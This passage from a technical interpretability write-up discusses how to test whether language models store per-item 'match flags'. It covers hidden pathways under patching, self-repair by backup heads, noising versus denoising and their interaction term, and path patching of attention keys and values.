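A flag experiment can avoid most of this dispute by searching in the residual stream and requiring a high share of switches to the predicted item. It should also include the whole-state patch. If patching one direction has a strong effect and patching the whole state has none, a dormant pathway is a likely explanation. A modest difference is less worrying, since even the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 outperformed the whole vector. The probe direction should be compared with the whole state in this way, because it had a much stronger effect than the whole vector in one of Wong and colleagues' comparisons.

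### States that the model never reaches

The state (0, 1) in the two-number example never occurs in a normal run. Grant and colleagues show that this problem is common. If natural states fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin, (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge, but taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside. They also measured that altered states were farther from natural states than natural states are from each other when using mean-difference patches, sparse autoencoders and Boundless DAS.

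An unnatural state is harmless if it differs from natural states only in directions that later layers ignore, or if a value is unusually large but has the same effect as a normal one, as in a behaviourally binary subspace. The harmful states are those that activate a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive in natural runs.

Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which a mean-difference patch does this. In terms of flags, the passing states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the failing states are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The mean difference is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). One of the network's hidden units computes

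the larger of 0 and *h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub> − *h*<sub>3</sub> − *h*<sub>4</sub>

The unit is 0 for all four natural states. Adding the mean difference to the first failing state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which raises the unit to 0.5. The network then classifies the state as passing, but only because of this unit, which no natural passing state activates. In the second failing state, the same patch causes the switch through an ordinary unit. A 100% success rate would therefore hide that only one of the two successes used the normal pathway.

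A hidden pathway can also have an effect that appears only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a context value to the network. After the patch, the network gives the expected answer when this value is below 0.75 but switches to a third class when it is above 0.75. Without the patch, no value below 1 would produce that class. A flag direction that works for "which is a vehicle?" should therefore also be tested on "what is the first vehicle?" and "how many are vehicles?"

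Their remedy is an additional term in the training of DAS. For each swap, they average natural states that have the values the patched state should have, and penalise the distance from that average:

total loss = DAS loss + *ε* · (½ · squared distance − ½ · cosine similarity)

In a 7-billion-parameter language model, small values of *ε* brought the patched states closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy. In a synthetic task, a version of the term that targeted only the relevant directions reduced a measure of the distance from 0.032 to 0.007. Accuracy stayed above 99%, and the learned directions worked better on classes outside the training data. But Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller distance does not rule out hidden pathways, and they have no general way to tell harmful cases from harmless ones.

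A drum is not a vehicle, so no ordinary prompt produces a state of "Drum" with a "yes" under the vehicle question, and the flag test has to depart somewhat from natural states. Predicates that depend on earlier text avoid this problem. If one prompt says that Anna owns the drum and another says that she owns the pen, both prompts can use the same question, "Which belongs to Anna?" "Drum" then passes in the first prompt and fails in the second, so the experimenter can compare the patched state with a natural passing state for the same question.

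### Limiting how flexible the search can be

The definition of a causal abstraction doesn't require a flag to lie along a straight direction, so a search could use a non-linear map from hidden vectors to flags. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, with no limit on the map, any network can be matched to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, including that different inputs produce different hidden states.

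If every combination of word and question leaves a different state at the item, a flexible enough map can decode "drum" and "musical instrument" from that state, compute that they match, and label the result a flag, even if the model never computed the match itself.

Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this on the task with John and Mary. Using non-linear maps, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights. They also aligned the task's algorithm with the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do the task. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score, so the complexity of the map may partly indicate what a model has learned.

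Linear maps do not have this problem, according to Sutter and colleagues, so it makes sense to begin with one direction or a few. But a linear search can miss a flag that the model stores in a more complicated form. An experimenter who tries a non-linear map should run the same search on an untrained copy of the model. If the copy scores nearly as well, the result is evidence of the map's flexibility rather than of match flags.

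### Attention heads for true and false

A direction that works across predicates would mean that the model has a common signal for "yes". *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs* (Ni, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports related evidence in Vicuna-33B, a model based on Llama. Its tasks combine facts in the prompt with general knowledge. One task lists three people and their traits, including "Steven is selfless", and asks whether Steven is altruistic.

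They traced the yes-or-no answers to four attention heads, two that respond to true statements and two to false ones. The heads compare parts of the statement with the facts in the prompt and write a signal for "true" or "false" into the residual stream at the statement's last word. The same heads were involved in tasks about genders, cities, kinds of things and their uses.

To test their role, Ni and colleagues activated the "true" heads and disabled the "false" ones when the correct answer was yes, and did the reverse when it was no. They identified the heads separately in each model, and the intervention raised average accuracy by 17% in Vicuna-7B, 14% in Vicuna-13B and 6% in Vicuna-33B. Because the intervention relied on knowing the correct answer, the gains show that the heads can influence the output, but not that they normally determine it.

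The signal also carried over to other material. Ni and colleagues trained a small classifier on only the activations of the four heads in Vicuna-33B. The classifier reached 87.07% accuracy at judging whether one sentence followed from or contradicted another, and 85.63% on a set of true and false statements. Vicuna-33B itself scored 96.80% and 89.69%.

These results make a general match signal more plausible, but they concern whole statements rather than items in a list. The activation Ni and colleagues measured is an attention weight, which indicates which positions a head attends to. They did not patch a head's output from one kind of statement into another.

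Separate heads for true and false also raise the possibility that a model stores "yes" and "no" as two signals instead of opposite values along one direction. Adding the mean difference would then add a "yes" and remove a "no" in one step. The neutral states from the erasure test could separate the two. Subtracting the average neutral state from the average passing state gives a "yes" direction, and subtracting it from the average failing state gives a "no" direction, provided that the experimenter controls for the other effects of having a question at all. If adding the "yes" direction to "Drum" has little effect until the "no" direction is removed, the stored "no" has an effect of its own.

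## Interpreting weak effects when two routes give the same answer

If a model both stores flags and compares the items with the question at the end, erasing the flags may change little, because the comparison still gives the right answer. Disabling the comparison may also change little, because the flags remain. Both routes can therefore look unimportant when tested one at a time.

A strong effect can also mislead. If planting a flag on "Drum" makes the model answer "Drum", the flag can determine the answer. But in ordinary prompts the flag and the late comparison agree, and the comparison alone might have been enough to produce the answer.

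### Backup heads and counterweights

This problem was known before the work on match flags. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023), Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes the sentences about John and Mary, and found three "name mover" heads that copy the correct name to the end. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), Gong, Lu and colleagues report that removing all three heads changes the correct name's lead, originally 2.57 logits, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

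McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect in 2023, and researchers now usually call it *self-repair*. It tends to be partial. Heimersheim and Nanda, citing the Hydra work, report that other components made up for about 70% of what the removed one had contributed. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) also found incomplete self-repair in models of many sizes and several families.

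Self-repair can occur without a second route. Some heads in GPT-2 small lower the score of the name the model is about to give. Removing the name movers leaves these heads with less to suppress, so the correct name's score falls less than expected. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of this self-repair to two such heads. It also describes heads that start to raise the correct name's score only after the name movers are removed.

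Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensating components don't switch on at all, because they respond to the removed signal in normal runs too. They studied true-or-false judgements in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. They changed the activation of these neurons in steps and measured how much other components contributed to the verdict. Their formula is

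contribution = *c* + *γλ*

where *λ* is 1 in a normal run, 0 when the signal is halfway between its true and false values, and −1 when it has the opposite value. A component with a negative *γ* is a *counterweight*, which contributes more as the signal weakens. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measures reduced suppression separately from increased help by other components. In GPT-2 XL with ten heads removed, increased help supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair. With twenty or more heads removed, it supplied at least twice as much as reduced suppression. Reduced suppression therefore doesn't explain all of the repair. This is compatible with Ahmad and colleagues' result, because these other components could still follow the straight line they describe.

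For a match flag, a small effect has at least three possible causes. A late comparison may always run alongside the flag, a backup may start only when the flag is missing, or a component that normally opposes the flagged item may have a weaker effect.

Changing the flag in steps would help distinguish a backup from the other explanations. In the earlier example, passing states averaged 7.8 along the flag direction and failing states averaged 2.8, so *λ* = 1, 0 and −1 correspond to values of 7.8, 5.3 and 2.8. The experimenter sets the flag in "Cherry" to each value and measures how much the filter heads add to that item's logit. Contributions of 2, 2 and 2 would suggest a comparison that ignores the flag. Contributions of 2, 3 and 4 would suggest a steady response to the flag, and 2, 2 and 6 would suggest a backup that starts only at the last step.

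The erasure test has no such scale. A neutral state of "Cherry" could lie anywhere along the flag direction, so inserting it might only partly remove the flag, or it might set the flag to a clear "no match".

### Damaging an intact run and restoring a damaged one

*Noising* means running the model on an intact prompt and replacing one part of its activations with a damaged version. *Denoising* means running it on a damaged prompt and restoring one part from the intact run. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that noising tests whether the part is necessary to maintain the behaviour, while denoising tests whether the part is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

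Suppose the intact prompt asks which item in a list is a fruit, and the damaged prompt asks which item in the same list is furniture. Both put the question before the list. The score is Cherry's logit minus Shirt's, which is 8 in the intact run and 0 in the damaged run, where neither item fits. The experimenter noises the flags by running the fruit prompt with the item states from the furniture prompt, and denoises them by running the furniture prompt with the item states from the fruit prompt.

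The table gives the scores for three ways in which the flags and the rest of the model could work together.

| | Either is enough | Both are needed | Their effects add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags and rest intact | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Flags damaged, rest intact | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Flags intact, rest damaged | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Both damaged | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss from noising the flags | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| Gain from denoising the flags | 8 | 0 | 5 |
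| Interaction (loss minus gain) | −8 | +8 | 0 |

If either route alone is enough to produce the answer, noising the flags suggests that they do nothing, while denoising them suggests that they do everything. If both routes are needed, noising suggests that the flags do everything, and denoising suggests that they do nothing. The two methods agree only when the effects of the routes are additive.

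In the first column, denoising gives 8 for the flags and would also give 8 for the rest of the model, although the whole effect is only 8, so these numbers are not shares of the total effect. A paper could truthfully report that restoring the flags recovers 100% of the behaviour when restoring another route does too.

An attention head can produce the first pattern even if it simply adds the two signals. Suppose that Cherry's flag contributes 5 to its attention score, the word's meaning contributes another 5, and the other four items score 0. The attention weight on "Cherry" is then

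both signals: *e*<sup>10</sup> / (*e*<sup>10</sup> + 4) ≈ 0.9998

one signal: *e*<sup>5</sup> / (*e*<sup>5</sup> + 4) ≈ 0.97

neither signal: 1 / 5 = 0.20

Removing either signal alone causes a drop of less than 0.03, but removing both causes a drop of 0.80. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) describes this kind of redundancy, in which several mechanisms feed the same saturated softmax.

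Automated searches for the components behind a behaviour also have trouble with redundancy. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) tested three methods on a tiny transformer in which either of two heads could produce the output alone, and no method identified both heads. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that noising cannot recover every input when any one is enough, and that denoising cannot do so when all are needed, so the remedy is to run both.

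### The interaction term

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, express the difference between the two methods as

NIE = PIE + INT

NIE, the natural indirect effect, is the loss from noising a component. PIE, the pure indirect effect, is the gain from denoising it. INT is the interaction, which measures how much more the component contributes when the rest of the model is intact than when the rest is damaged:

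INT = *Y*(both intact) − *Y*(only component intact) − *Y*(only rest intact) + *Y*(neither intact)

where *Y* is the score. If either route is enough, INT is 8 − 8 − 8 + 0 = −8, and the formula gives 0 = 8 − 8. If both are needed, INT is 8 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 8, and the formula gives 8 = 0 + 8.

The strongest name mover in GPT-2 small, head 9 of layer 9, is close to the first case. Restoring it in a damaged run raises the score by 2.575 logits, but damaging it in an intact run lowers the score by only 0.294, because INT is −2.281. The head ranks first by denoising and twelfth by noising.

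Denoising can miss heads that noising shows to be important. The heads that detect the repeated name in these sentences are an example. They have a PIE of about zero because they depend on later heads that are missing from the damaged run. Denoising could also miss a match flag if the heads that read it work only when the rest of the prompt calls for a choice between items.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the two rankings across all the attention heads of several models. The correlation between them was only 0.15 on the name task in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 on a task about years in GPT-2 XL. But in GPT-2 small, it was 0.996 on a task in which the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural.

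The similarity of the prompts explains much of this range. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

|INT| ≤ change in the component × change in the rest × maximum curvature

The first two terms are the lengths of the differences between the intact and damaged activations. Curvature measures how far the later layers depart from simple addition. If a closer pair of prompts halves both differences, the largest possible interaction falls to at most a quarter of its previous value, as long as the curvature doesn't increase.

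However, noising with a close pair can miss components that process what the two prompts share. In GPT-2 small, the correlation on the name task was 0.919 when the damaged prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it replaced all the names with unrelated ones. But the swapped prompt still contained a repeated name, so the four heads that help process the repetition ranked too low under noising to count as part of the circuit. Changing "fruit" to "vehicle" in a list prompt likewise leaves intact whatever the two questions share, such as the instruction to choose one item.

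In question-last prompts with the same list, the item states don't differ between the runs, so their interaction with the rest is exactly zero.

An average can also hide interactions. If either route is enough in half the prompts and both are needed in the other half, interactions of −8 and +8 average to zero, as if the effects added up. This is a realistic risk because the PIE of 22 of the 26 heads in the GPT-2 circuit varied between prompts by more than its average size. The experimenter should therefore calculate the interaction for each prompt before averaging.

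### Damaging sets of heads

When an experimenter damages two sets of heads, *A* and *B*, in an intact run, the losses satisfy

loss from both = loss from *A* + loss from *B* + cross-interaction

A positive cross-interaction means that each set matters more when the other is damaged, as with backups. INT has the opposite sign. For example, if either of two routes is enough on its own, damaging one causes a drop of 0 and damaging both causes a drop of 8, so the cross-interaction is +8 and INT is −8.

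Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that damaging the 26 heads of the GPT-2 circuit lowered the score by 4.75 logits, but damaging all 144 heads in the model, including those 26, lowered it by only 3.68. Damaging only the other 118 heads lowered the score by 1.44, so they helped when the circuit was intact. When the circuit was already damaged, they pushed the model towards the wrong name, and damaging them as well raised the score by 1.08.

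This complicates the usual control with random heads. Sen Sharma and colleagues found that blocking 79 random heads hardly affected accuracy on question-last prompts, but the same heads might matter once the flags are gone, or might even reduce accuracy. An experiment that erases the flags and blocks the filter heads therefore needs its own control, which erases the flags and blocks random heads.

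The same study shows why a backup can be hard to label. After Vaidyanathan and colleagues damaged the name movers, the contribution of head 2 of layer 10 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, as expected. But the contributions of three other heads that Wang and colleagues had called backups stayed about the same. Gong and colleagues, who set heads to zero instead of inserting activations from another prompt, could identify the eight named backups with an AUC of 0.941. The kind of damage may therefore affect which heads appear to compensate.

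Gong and colleagues found the backups by measuring

growth = effect of removing a head after the main heads have gone − effect of removing it from the intact model

Measuring each head only in the intact model reached an AUC of at most 0.665. A perfectly dormant backup can provably look identical to an irrelevant component until the main route is removed. To test for flags, the experimenter could erase the item states first and then look for heads whose removal does more damage than it did in the intact model. This search would not depend on the 79 filter heads, which Sen Sharma and colleagues identified from question-last prompts.

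### A two-by-two test

The most direct way to test for two routes is to damage the flags, the filter heads, both or neither, in each question order. Sen Sharma and colleagues have published some of these results for Llama-70B. The table gives accuracy on single-match prompts that the model answered correctly without a patch.

| Question order | Item states | Filter heads intact | Filter heads blocked |
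|---|---|---|---|
| Question first | intact | 100% by selection | not published |
| Question first | neutral, so flags erased | 46.09% | not published |
| Question last | intact, without flags | 100% by selection | 22.5% |
| Question last | neutral | 96.06% | not published |

The missing results for question-first prompts would be the most informative. The next table shows what several combinations of results would suggest. For comparison, accuracy is 46% when only the flags are erased, and chance is about 20%.

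| Only filter heads blocked | Flags erased and filter heads blocked | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| about 100% | about 20% | Other heads read the flags, and the filter heads supply the answers that survive erasure. |
| about 100% | about 46% | The model needs the filter heads in neither case, and the surviving answers have another source, such as the commas. |
| about 74% | about 20% | Flags decide some prompts and filter heads decide others. |
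| about 46% | about 46% | The filter heads read the flags, and a third route answers the remaining prompts. |
| about 20% | about 20% | Both routes pass through the filter heads, which probably read the flags themselves. |

If the filter heads read the flags, blocking those heads does not isolate the flag route, because it stops them from getting any information from the items, including both word meanings and flags. An experimenter who assumed that filter heads only make late comparisons would see accuracy fall to 20% and wrongly conclude that the model relies on those comparisons even when the question comes first.

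Holding the filter heads' outputs fixed would help identify this case. The experimenter first saves what these heads write at the last two tokens in an intact question-first run, then erases the flags and forces the heads to write the saved outputs.

- If the filter heads had been reading the flags, their saved outputs already point to "Cherry", and accuracy should rise from 46% towards 100%.
- If they are backups that start only after erasure, the saved outputs contain little about the answer, and accuracy should fall towards 20%.
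- If they make the same late comparison with or without flags, the saved outputs change little, and accuracy should stay near 46%.

Gong and colleagues used the second prediction on GPT-2 small. After removing the name movers, they held the compensating heads at their normal outputs, and the correct name's lead fell sharply.

Sen Sharma and colleagues blocked the filter heads only at the last token, so information can still leak through "Answer". In the two-by-two test, blocking the heads at both tokens would prevent this. The experimenter should also use the same lists in all eight conditions, keeping only those that the model answers correctly in both orders.

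Results should include logit differences as well as accuracy. If each kind of damage alone reduces accuracy from 100% to 30%, both together cannot reduce it much further, since guessing still gives about 20%. The two 70-point losses would seem to overlap heavily, even if the two routes were independent and their effects on the logits added up.

A related test in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* compares the effects of removing a component from the full model and from a stripped-down version. A larger effect in the stripped-down version suggests that the full model contains a hidden substitute for the component. But the comparison works only if the removal does almost no harm in the full model, because otherwise it may already have disrupted the model's normal processing. Erasing the flags in Llama-70B does not meet this condition on average, though it may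 on individual prompts. Blocking the filter heads in question-first prompts might also meet it, which is another reason to test that case.

### Finding the heads that read the flag

A more precise experiment changes what a chosen head reads from the items and leaves everything else alone. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the general method, *path patching*, in which a patch affects one receiving component instead of everything that comes later. For an attention head, the experimenter can separately replace the items' keys, which guide its attention, and their values, which it copies. For the fruit and vehicle questions, with the question first and the same list, the experiment goes like this:

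1. Run the vehicle prompt, and save the chosen heads' keys and values at all five items.
2. Run the fruit prompt, but give these heads the saved keys when they attend from "Answer" and the colon. Leave their queries and values unchanged.
3. Record their attention and the logits of the five items.
4. Repeat the run with only the values replaced, and then with both replaced.

Step 2 is the key patch suggested earlier for the multiple-choice heads, and the predictions are the same. Attention should move to "Ambulance" if the keys contain a flag and stay on "Cherry" if they contain only word meanings.

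This patch can also test a rival that whole-state planting could not exclude, in which each item state contains the word and a copy of the requested category side by side. Suppose a key is the sum of an item part and a question part. Replacing "fruit" with "vehicle" then changes every item's attention score by the same amount:

change in score = query · (vehicle part − fruit part)

If the scores were 4, 0, 0, 1 and 0, they might become 6, 2, 2, 3 and 2. The softmax still gives the five items the same relative weights, so "Cherry" still comes first. Attention can move to "Ambulance" only if the question has changed the keys differently for different items. Real keys don't follow this pattern exactly, because of normalisation and position encoding, and a question can also strengthen one meaning of a word. Even so, a large and consistent shift in attention would be good evidence that the model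 has already combined the item with the question.

A head may also read the flag through its values, and then its attention pattern reveals nothing. Imagine a head that gives each of the five items a weight of 0.2, with values that contain the item's name if it has a flag and nothing otherwise. The output is

0.2 × (Cherry + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0) = 0.2 × Cherry

Values from the vehicle run would change the output to 0.2 × Ambulance without changing the attention weights. Evidence from values needs more care, because a value could also contain a copy of the category that a later component compares with the question.

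Replacing the keys of one head may have little effect, because other heads can still read the original flags. The experimenter can first replace the keys of all heads together, then search for a small group using the same kind of mask that found the filter heads, but over keys instead of queries. Training and testing should use separate predicates. In Llama-70B, groups of eight heads share the same keys and values, so the code has to give each chosen head its own copy of the keys. Otherwise the patch also changes what the other seven heads in its group read.

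The experimenter needs to test the group of heads by both noising and denoising. For noising, the experimenter gives these heads neutral keys and values in an otherwise intact run. For denoising, the experimenter erases the flags everywhere, then restores the original keys and values to these heads alone. If denoising raises accuracy from 46% to nearly 100%, it is sufficient for this group alone to have access to the original item states. If noising the same heads barely lowers accuracy, other heads can probably read the flags too, or a late comparison can replace them.

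The group may include many of the 79 filter heads. If so, the last row of the two-by-two predictions would have a simple explanation: the same heads detect a flag when the question comes first and compare meanings when it comes last. If the two groups hardly overlap, blocking each group in turn would separate the routes more cleanly. The experimenter should also run these patches on the commas.
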